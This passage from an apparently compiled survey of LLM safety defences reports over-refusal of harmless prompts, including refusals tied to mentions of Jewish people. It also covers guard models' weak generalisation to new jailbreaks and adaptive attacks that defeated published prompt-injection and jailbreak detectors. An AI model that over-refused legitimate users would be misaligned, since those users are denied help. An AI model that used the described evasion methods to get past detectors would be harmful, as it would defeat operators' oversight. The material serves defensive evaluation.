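Average refusal rates can also hide which users are refused. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. The model treated the mention of a religion as a sign of danger, much as a keyword rule would.

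An operator can sometimes avoid refusals of harmless prompts without retraining the model. *DDOR* finds the phrases in a harmless prompt that trigger a refusal and rewrites only those. On OR-Bench, this resolved about 61% of refusals by Qwen3-30B and 62% by DeepSeek-V3.1. Rewriting the whole prompt resolved about 72% for both but changed its meaning more. An attacker could use the same technique to disguise a harmful request, so an operator who rewrites users' messages would still need to check the replies.

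### After a false alarm

XSTest and OR-Bench score one reply to one message, so they do not measure whether a wrongly refused user can still get help later in the conversation. *Useless but Safe?* tests this with 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. For each request, it lists the pieces of harmless information the user needs, about 18 on average, and counts how many the model provides. The table gives the percentage provided in the first reply, in a single reply when the user states the purpose from the start, and over a whole conversation with or without clarification.

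| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at once | Conversation with clarification | Conversation without clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 65.4 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 52.1 | 57.4 | 31.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 28.5 |

Users who explained their purpose later eventually got slightly more than those who stated it at the start, although they also had several replies to get it from. After a clarification, some models mostly repeated earlier material, and others also became less safe. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, the average score for the worst reply in each conversation rose from 1.4 to 2.7 for GPT-5.4 and from 2.0 to 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that refused firmly at first was not much safer by the end.

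The longest of these conversations contain only six model replies, but a false alarm can affect a conversation for longer than that. In Li and colleagues' formula, if λ is 0.8, a suspicious message still has about a third of its original weight five turns later (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A student's next unusual question could then push the score over the threshold, even though the same question would have passed in a new conversation.

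Misleading replies can also make later turns incoherent. Suppose the film assistant gives a student a false ending on the third turn, and on the tenth the student asks why the supposed killer appears in the sequel. The assistant has to invent an explanation, contradict itself or admit that it lied. MT-Bench-101 would detect this only if the defence raised a false alarm during one of the benchmark's harmless conversations. The completion rates that Belaire and colleagues report for critic-guided sampling don't cover the conversation after a harmless user gets an answer, and a refusal rate on live traffic only counts refusals.

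Interviews suggest that the later effects of a refusal matter to users. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) studied refusals in conversations about mental health through a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16 users and professionals. It used the interviews to identify five stages at which harm can arise, from people's expectations before they ask for help to what they do after a refusal. Researchers could test these effects by running the same harmless conversation twice, with a false alarm on the third turn in one version, and comparing the replies on the tenth turn and whether the user has left by then.

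## How do rules and learned detectors fare on attacks they have not seen?

Operators often face attacks that did not exist, or that nobody had collected, when developers built the defence. Researchers call all of these "unseen", although some are much less familiar than others.

### What "unseen" can mean

| What is new | Example for the film assistant | What the detector has met before |
|---|---|---|
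| The prompt | The screenwriter message about another thriller | The disguise and the harm |
| The attack family | A request in cipher, after training on role-play | The harm |
| The harm | A role-play request for an actor's home address | The disguise |
| The language | The screenwriter message in Bengali | The disguise and the harm, in English |
| The date | A jailbreak that users invent after release | Possibly nothing similar |

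To test detection of new attack families, *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a detector on every type of jailbreak except one, tests it on the remaining type, and repeats this for each type. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) instead tests its detector, FrameShield, on harmful goals that were absent from its calibration data, and reports that it still performed well. This doesn't show how FrameShield would handle a new disguise.

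A guard model built on a language model may also have been pretrained on web text describing ciphers and role-play jailbreaks, so an attack family held out of its safety training may not be new to it. Only a test with attacks that appeared after the guard's release rules this out.

Some new attack families closely resemble old ones. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a detector meant to recognise prompts from attack methods it has not seen. It measures how poorly the prompts fit the closest known method. Across eleven held-out methods, this distance correlated at 0.98 with how well the detector recognised a method as new. A method that resembles a known one is therefore hard to recognise as new, although the resemblance may make it easier to block. Recognising a new method is still useful because the operator then knows to collect examples and update the defence.

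### How test prompts leak into training data

Researchers publish their test prompts so that others can compare results. A developer who later collects jailbreaks from the web may pick up some of these prompts, perhaps through another dataset that copied them. Deleting exact copies is not enough, because the training data may still contain the same jailbreak template with a different request at the end. Developers may also choose between versions of a guard by their benchmark scores, which fits the guard to the benchmark even if no test prompt enters the training data.

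Suppose a guard catches 95% of the attacks in its training data and 50% of all others. If 80% of a benchmark's attacks leaked into that data, the guard's recall on the benchmark is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. The operator sees a good score even though the guard misses half of new attacks.

*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for text and images, reports that guards trained on jailbreak templates now score near the maximum on several jailbreak benchmarks. It warns that an average score can hide overfitting to the peculiarities of the training examples.

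### Ten guards on 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the performance of ten guard models on public and new prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections, including jailbreaks that users had shared in 2022 and 2023. The other 145 were new and mostly placed a request in a professional setting, such as research or a corporate security check.

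On the full set, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy at 85.3% (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%). WildGuard-7B reached 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%) and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B reached 81.0% (78.9% to 83.0%). The order changed on the new prompts. The table gives percentages for the nine guards for which Young reports separate results. The recall columns follow from Young's overall figures and contain ranges because the results on the ten harmless new prompts are unknown.

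| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
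| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |

Young concludes that every guard became substantially worse on new prompts, but the accuracy figures exaggerate the change. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B comes close to doing that, and its accuracy fell by 26 points while its recall hardly changed. Qwen3Guard did get much worse, catching about nine in ten public attacks but only about a third of the new ones.

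The guards at the top of the table are not clearly the best choice for new attacks. LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly judged only about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. The margin of error on the new set is about 8 points either way, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, but a small gap between public and new prompts can also mean that a guard is mediocre on both.

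Some errors occurred because the detectors answered the request as a chatbot would, instead of giving a verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its outputs and Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6%, and the answers included complete disinformation articles. A list of banned words can also miss an attack, but it can't produce a harmful reply because it doesn't generate text.

Young suggests that leaked test prompts may explain the gap, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts are also a different kind of attack. One public example asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one new example, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. An honest employee could send the same message, so letting it through is not clearly a mistake. Testing the guards on newly written requests as blunt as the public ones would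 show how much of the gap comes from leakage and how much from the harder prompts.

Some attacks were hard to catch even though they were public. On average, the guards missed 46% of the harmful jailbreaks from the 2022–2023 collection, compared with 8% to 24% of the direct requests in JailbreakBench, depending on the category. They missed 87% of the new prompts with a business framing.

Stable results under different instructions are poor evidence that a guard will recognise a new attack. Young also varied the instructions given to five of the guards, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only 1 point across seven versions. Young takes this as a sign that Qwen3Guard understands harm rather than surface patterns, but it also had the largest gap between public and new prompts.

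### Rules and learned detectors on the same attacks

Few studies test a rule and a learned detector on the same attacks. The most extensive here is the survey by Wang and colleagues, who tested 13 versions of nine defences. They class SmoothLLM as rule-based, and the perplexity filter, two detectors that use gradients (GradSafe and Gradient Cuff) and Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard as model-based. The other four (Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner and SelfDefend) use a full language model, and SelfDefend can first summarise what the user wants.

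The table shows the percentage of attacks that five of the defences let through when checking messages to Llama-3-8B. The perplexity filter is rule-based, and the other four are learned. TAP uses a language model to search through many rewordings of a request, and LLM-Fuzzer mutates jailbreak templates written by people. ActorAttack, like X-Teaming, spreads the request over several turns.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
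|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks shared by users | 100 | 0 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| GCG | 62 | 8 | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 42 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| TAP | 100 | 94 | 46 | 6 | 7 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 100 | 0 | 68 | 0 | 2 |
| DrAttack | 100 | 94 | 84 | 50 | 36 |
| Requests in Bengali | 100 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 35 |
| ActorAttack | 100 | 100 | 97 | 76 | 74 |
| X-Teaming | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Average | 96 | 60 | 70 | 35 | 28 |

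The perplexity filter stopped some GCG strings and no other attacks. It did much better on GCG strings optimised against another model, Vicuna-13B. It let through only 4% of these, compared with 39% for Llama Guard and 100% for GradSafe. A rule can therefore beat a learned detector when the attack has the feature that the rule measures.

Prompt Guard stopped every jailbreak that users had shared and every attack from LLM-Fuzzer, which builds on similar templates. It let through 94% of TAP's rewordings and nearly every attack written in Bengali or spread over several turns. This suggests it learned to recognise jailbreak templates but not harmful requests in general. Such a detector may be little better than a list of patterns on unfamiliar attacks.

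WildGuard and GuardReasoner did much better across the single-message attacks in English, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the attacks with each guard's training data, so the test does not show which attacks were new to them. X-Teaming, published in April 2025, is more recent than all the tested guards. Twelve of the 13 guard versions each let through at least 91% of its attacks, and the other, Gradient Cuff, let through 71%. The attack's novelty is one possible reason. Another is that X-Teaming revises its messages in response to the defended system.

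How much a better detector helps also depends on the model it protects. Llama-3-8B refuses many attacks by itself, so its average attack success rate was only 23.7% without a defence. The rate was 23.9% with the perplexity filter and 13.5% with GuardReasoner. For Vicuna-13B, which has weaker safety training, the three rates were 64.9%, 57.0% and 15.6%.

### What the extra detection costs

The perplexity filter had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 versions on harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble attacks. According to Wang and colleagues' scaled scores, GuardReasoner flagged at least about 10% of these prompts and WildGuard at least about 12%. The version of SelfDefend that looks directly for harmful passages flagged 22%. The learned guards' higher recall therefore comes partly from flagging prompts more readily. Lowering the filter's cut-off would not close the gap in recall, because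 fluent attacks are about as predictable as ordinary messages.

An operator can reduce false alarms by having the guard check the model's reply together with the message. For WildGuard, this lowered the false-positive rate on OR-Bench from above 10% to below 5%, while the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B stayed similar (15.8%, compared with 14.3% with the message alone). Most of the defences delayed the reply by about half a second or less, but GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff took much longer. GuardReasoner also used the most graphics memory.

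Wang and colleagues combine security, delay, memory and false alarms into a single score. Prompt Guard ranks first, although it lets through 60% of attacks. The version of GuardReasoner that checks messages ranks last, below even the perplexity filter, because three of the five equally weighted measures do not assess how well a defence catches attacks. The separate figures are more useful to an operator worried about attacks.

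### What a fair comparison needs

A perplexity filter with one standard cut-off is a poor example of a rule-based defence. The regular expressions that Peng and colleagues tested are a better example, because a language model wrote them from the same example attacks that the researchers used to fine-tune a guard. The guard did better than the regular expressions on altered versions of those attacks, which is the clearest evidence that learning helps a defence generalise, at least within known kinds of attack.

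Other comparisons reveal little about the two approaches. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) reports a detection rate of zero for two keyword methods that it compares with its own learned detector. One method searches replies for refusals and the other for signs of compliance, but the small model in the test had no safety training and produced no structured refusals. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not meaningful.

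Keyword rules can also distort results when researchers use them to score attacks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the average attack success rate was 51.3% when scored with a rule that searches replies for refusal phrases, and 22.6% when scored with a language model. Attack success rates from studies that use keyword rules are therefore not comparable with those from studies that use a language model as the judge.

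A fair test would develop both kinds of defence from the same example attacks, set them to the same false-positive rate, and then try them on a family of attacks absent from those examples. Even without such a test, one can predict which new attacks a rule will miss, because it is clear what the rule measures. A learned detector can recognise an attack that shares no particular words with earlier ones, but an operator can find out which attacks it recognises only by testing it.

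### Guards that read new rules

Guards can also face a policy they were not trained on. Suppose the film service, which has forbidden only spoilers, decides to forbid unannounced casting news as well. If its guard reads a written policy, as RSafe does, the operator can add the new rule to the text. However, the guard may keep applying the rules it was trained on instead of following the new text.

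Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, tested this with financial services policies, which forbid things like market misconduct and disclosing confidential information. Llama-Guard-3-8B's F1 fell from 77% on a familiar policy to 65% on the financial one. The general model it was built on, which had no guard training, scored 83% and 81%. In four of five such pairs, the general model did better than the guard on the financial policy, apparently because safety training had fitted the guards to particular rules.

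Augmented policy training, the remedy that Liu, Baldini and colleagues propose, changes the policy during training in two ways:

- **Deleting categories.** The developers remove between one and five categories of harm at random. If the message is unsafe, they keep at least one category that it violates. The guard must then choose among the categories that are left.
- **Editing definitions.** A language model rewrites the policy so that a message it used to allow is now forbidden, and the label changes to match. For example, "Who plays the detective in the sequel?" is harmless under a rule against spoilers but becomes a violation once the policy also covers casting news.

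As in GSPR's training, the changes force the guard to use the policy it is given. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, for two small models after three kinds of training.

| Training | Llama-3.2-1B, familiar policy | Llama-3.2-1B, financial policy | Gemma-2-2B, familiar policy | Gemma-2-2B, financial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 54 | 82 | 81 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 87 | 71 | 87 | 75 |
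| Augmented policy training | 87 | 83 | 87 | 80 |

The method clearly helped Llama. With Gemma, it mostly repaired the damage done by ordinary training, and on the financial policy Gemma did no better than without training. Duplicating the original data lowered Llama's F1 on the financial policy from 71% to 67%, so the improvement does not come from having more examples. Deleting categories alone raised F1 to 77%, editing definitions alone made the guard flag everything, and doing both raised F1 to 83%.

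The edits only turn allowed messages into forbidden ones, so no training example shows an unsafe message becoming acceptable because the operator has lifted a rule. Liu, Baldini and colleagues explain that edits that make a message acceptable are harder to automate, since a message may violate several rules at once. An operator who wants to relax a rule, such as a security company that has to discuss hacking, should therefore test that change separately.

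### Shieldstral's yes-or-no questions

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, lets the operator write the policy as a yes-or-no question for the model to answer, such as "Does this message try to find out how a film ends?" Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the company chose this design because the same content can be fine for a cybersecurity tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, so no single list of harms suits both.

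The score comes from the model's raw values for the two answers, z_yes and z_no:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If z_yes is 1 and z_no is −1, the score is 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 0.37), or about 0.88. The standard threshold is 0.5. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 54 million examples. For about 4.4 million of them, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it violated one rule but not a closely related one. For example, a text about setting fire to a house with people asleep inside might come with one question about violence and another about a neighbouring category. The answer is yes to the first and no to the second, so the model has to use the question to get both right.

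To test Shieldstral on unfamiliar rules, Calvi and colleagues wrote a separate set of 52 narrow categories and used different language models to produce the test messages. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is almost seven times as large and reasons before it answers, reached 94.1%. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports 91.8% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B. Shieldstral scored lowest of the three, so its advantage is speed, which comes from producing only a single token.

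These rules were only partly new. Ten of the 12 broad classes in the test have a rough counterpart in the training data, though none of the narrow categories matches exactly. The test and the training data also use the same method of rewriting texts into closely related pairs, so Shieldstral had already been trained on the format.

On a validation set, training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1%, which Calvi and colleagues take as evidence that the model generalises to unseen policies. However, flagging every example would have given an F1 of about 77%, because about 62% of the examples were violations, judging by the accuracy of a model that never flagged anything. Adding the rewritten texts raised F1 to 84.4%, and combining several trained versions raised it to 88.7%, so the evidence for generalisation comes from those later steps.

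### A new rule and a new disguise

To block a disguised request, a guard has to work out what the user is asking for and then decide whether the policy forbids it. A new rule changes the second task, and the operator helps by writing the rule down, whereas a new disguise makes the first task harder and the attacker has a strong incentive not to explain it.

In the screenwriter example, a guard may correctly interpret the service's rule against spoilers and still fail to detect that reading out the last page would give away the ending. The operator could have Shieldstral check whether a message uses role-play to obtain an ending, but only after someone has noticed that trick.

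Suppose a guard works out the real request behind 40% of disguised messages and, when it does, applies an unfamiliar rule correctly 70% of the time. It then catches 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the attacks. Training it to apply the rule correctly 90% of the time would raise the total to only 36%. Working out the real request behind 80% of the messages would instead double the total to 56%.

Neither study of new policies measures the first figure. Liu, Baldini and colleagues say they did not study jailbreaks, and Shieldstral's test of unfamiliar rules leaves out the jailbreak categories that were in its training data. RSafe's results suggest only that a better policy text helps somewhat with disguised prompts. Measuring both abilities would require testing plain and disguised violations of the same new rule.

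## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most of the tests so far used attacks that researchers wrote without considering the defence being tested. A real attacker can see that a message failed, change it and try again. If the film service tests a detector on 1,000 known jailbreaks and the detector stops 990, the service still doesn't know how long a determined user would need to find another that works. Other users could then copy it.

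### The worst case and the attacker's access

A fixed test measures an average over a given set of messages. Robustness concerns the worst case:

worst-case success = max over a in A of success(a, defence)

Here A is the set of attackers that the operator wants to withstand, including those who know how the defence works. Any test tries only a few members of A, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum attack success rate. A high rate proves a defence is weak, but a low one may only mean the testers did not try hard enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break a defence, and that even a failure to break it proves nothing.

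They distinguish three levels of access:

- **Full access.** The attacker has the model's weights, can read its activations and can calculate gradients.
- **Scores only.** The attacker can send any message and sees the probabilities or scores that come back.
- **Replies only.** The attacker sees just the text of the reply or a bare verdict.

Anyone who downloads an open guard model has full access to it, while users of the film assistant see only its replies. An attacker can also know how a defence is designed without having full access to it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows a defence's instructions and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients.

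The attacker's budget of queries, computing power and time also matters. GCG normally tries 512 candidates at each of its 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. Nasr and colleagues allow a large budget because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer security comparable to encryption.

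### Why a 1% success rate can be high

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At p = 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for the same chance.

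The calculation depends on what the 1% means. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own success probability. If an attack always works on one request in 100 and never on the others, its average success rate is 1%, but 300 attempts at each request still succeed only on that one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the attempts must also differ, which requires randomness in either the attack or the system under attack. Sending the same message 300 times to a detector that always gives it the same verdict amounts to one attempt.

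*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite measure, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack with a 50% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding all five times. The 97% figure matters more to an operator who wants to prevent even a single harmful reply.

### Twelve defences under attack

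Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. They used gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search in which a language model revises earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 participants. They did not try every method on every defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although most developers had reported success rates near zero.

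Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, and the other ten target prompt injection. Either kind could stop working once the attacker adapts to it. The defences fall into four groups.

Some defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search attack succeeded in more than 95% of cases. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on a model already trained against prompt injection, so the low rate is not due to the instructions alone. RPO optimises an added instruction against known jailbreaks, but attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it in 98% of cases and gradient-based attacks in 96%.

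**Training on attacks.** Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test, but the search reached 96%. He and colleagues' adaptive attacks on smaller models with the same defence had average success rates of only 12.5% and 5.0%, so a test with adaptive attackers can still greatly underestimate the worst case.

**Detectors.** With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the search succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor. It succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71%. The attacker could see each detector's verdict and confidence score, which most real users cannot.

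Some defences rely on secrets. MELON runs an AI agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. On a Llama model, the attack search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about this design and in 95% with it. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text. Its developers trained it in a game against an attacker, yet Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

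The next table shows the defences they tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for AI agents. All figures except those in the last column are percentages. The median number of queries covers only successful searches.

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 |
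| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 |

PIGuard did better, but with it the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks. Many successful attacks looked like ordinary workplace instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many harmless texts.

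The search's success rate also depends on the model being protected. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates. They also say that the search's results vary a good deal between runs, which may explain some of the differences.

### What the human attackers achieved

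Nasr and colleagues report that participants in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes, beat every challenge. Individual submissions rarely worked. Against Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded. At a 0.2% success rate, about 1,500 independent submissions, or three each from 500 people, would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The published rate for a few challenges is 0.0%. If participants did beat those challenges, the rate must have been rounded down from less than one success in 2,000 submissions.

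The success rates per submission are a poor measure of the defences, since they depend on who took part and how much they had practised. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it, although PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

Participants and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. The search solved 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while participants collectively solved all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people had the chance to try while the search ran once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best solved 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

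### What remains untested

The study does not compare hand-written rules with learned detectors. None of the 12 defences is a keyword list, a set of patterns or a perplexity filter, and the tests vary so much that Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by their results.

The attacker learned from each failure, but no defence is reported to have updated during the test, so the results provide little evidence about rapid response to new jailbreaks. The attacker's search often needed only a few dozen queries, so a daily update would usually come too late to prevent the first success, but it might stop other people from reusing the attack.

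The study also tested a limited range of training methods. Nasr and colleagues argue that training has made image recognition meaningfully robust only when developers optimised new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they used. Self-play applies this idea to language models, but none of the 12 defences is a self-play method such as Self-RedTeam. Data Sentinel comes closest, and its failure suggests that training against one attacker may not protect against a stronger one.

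*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a guard that its developers improved over repeated rounds of attack. They then froze the guard and let the attacker adapt to it. Attacks still succeeded less often than with no guard in all six risk categories. The success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for privacy, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks on the agent's specification. The attacker had three rounds of revision, far fewer than the hundreds of queries that Nasr and colleagues' search could use.

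### Rules and learned defences against an attacker who knows them

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make a more direct comparison in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They placed seven defences around Vicuna-7B and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests. They used a genetic search that combined fluent sentences and took the defence into account, except in one case where adapting to it would have required too many resources.

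Without a defence, the search succeeded in 74% of cases. An 8-billion-parameter guard model reduced this to 3%, and a voting method like SmoothLLM reduced it to 65%. The other five defences made no measurable difference. They included a windowed perplexity filter, a simple statistic for unusual tokens, and two probes, which are learned classifiers that read the protected model's activations.

The guard model clearly did better than the rules, but the probes did not, so learning from data was not enough alone. Before the attack, one probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.93, yet it blocked none of the attack prompts, because the search moved their scores into the range of harmless messages. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the statistic and the probes to block 1% of ordinary instructions but did not set the guard to the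 same rate. The search also used only fluent text, which perplexity filters are known to handle poorly.

Even the guard's 3% depends on the attacker. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Operators often hope that a second defence will catch what the first one misses. If two defences let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same messages, the share that passes both is:

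p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the defences tend to fail on the same messages. If each lets through 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks pass both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% pass both. In the experiment, every comparison precise enough to detect a difference showed more attacks getting through the combined defences than predicted from their separate results. The combination also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

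### Detectors that read activations

An attacker with full access can optimise a message against the signal a detector measures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, did this to four detectors that use activations or gradients. They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and adapted GCG to evade it. They then proposed a replacement, MTK, and attacked it too. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected and the percentage that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

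| Detector | Llama-2-7B: detected | Llama-2-7B: successful and undetected | Vicuna-7B: detected | Vicuna-7B: successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4 | 78 | 0 | 90 |
| SaP | 0 | 62 | 0 | 92 |
| HSF | 28 | 48 | 0 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 12 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
| MTK | 76 | 17 | 85 | 13 |

MTK compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the protected model, it sorts the references by how similar their activations are to those of the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Harmless prompts should stay close to harmless references at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to move between harmful and harmless neighbours. MTK flags such unusual sequences of ranks without needing any examples of jailbreaks.

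Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks against MTK and tried each at nine settings. They report an average detection rate of 85%, but this average includes six settings in which the attack never jailbroke the model. In another setting, detection fell to 29%, but the jailbreak then worked only 21% of the time, so the attacker had to trade jailbreak success against avoiding detection.

The figures for attacks that both succeed and escape detection are products of the two separate rates, such as 0.72 × 0.24 ≈ 0.17 for MTK on Llama. Multiplying the rates is correct only if jailbreaking the model and escaping detection are independent. If nearly all the undetected prompts also jailbreak the model, the true figure could be as high as 24%.

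All three attacks relied on gradients, but an attacker can't calculate a gradient through MTK's rankings, so Zhang and colleagues used approximations. An attacker who searches by checking only whether each message passes doesn't need gradients, and might find attacks that these approximations missed.

MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, compared with 55% for SelfDefend. But MTK's reference collection included 200 OR-Bench prompts, so it already had examples of that kind of prompt. When Zhang and colleagues gave SelfDefend similar examples, it flagged 26%.

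### Breaking and replacing JBShield

JBShield, another detector that reads activations, looks for one signal of harmful content and one of a jailbreak, and flags a message only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers tested it against adaptive versions of GCG and reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a different attack for the same model and reached success rates of up to 53.4% in their main tests. The attack kept the signal of harmful content below its threshold, so the message passed even though the jailbreak signal was always present. The procedure produced an attack for 88 of the original 100 requests, and 47 of those 88 obtained harmful replies. JBShield can also alter the model's activations to encourage a safe reply, which reduced the rate to 30.7%.

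Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and repeated the attack each time. The attack still succeeded in 43.6% to 64.1% of cases. An update that moves the thresholds helps little if the weakness in the decision rule remains.

The replacement defence, RTV, measures how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusal. It measures this in three layers at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per message. RTV compares these numbers with the usual patterns for harmless and plainly harmful requests and flags a message that fits neither. It relies on the model to refuse plainly harmful requests.

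RTV detected all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had produced against JBShield. They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and up to 600 steps per request. The best attack succeeded in 7% of cases and took 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield, mainly because failed attempts ran to or near the limit. Successful attempts averaged 181 steps, about 4.6 times the JBShield average.

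RTV may do worst against an attack that was not designed to evade it. It detected only 58% of prompts from PAIR, which writes fluent jailbreaks, while JBShield detected 77%. Some of the prompts RTV missed may not produce a harmful reply, but an attacker would still have good reason to start with PAIR. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on only one model.

Like JBShield, MTK and RTV were tested by their own developers. The MTK and RTV results are useful evidence that a more complex signal is harder to evade, but JBShield's history shows why independent attacks are necessary.

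### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders can object that these tests assume unusually patient and well-informed attackers. Many people who try a jailbreak copy one from the internet and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues do not consider detectors secure, but they accept that detectors have practical value against such users.

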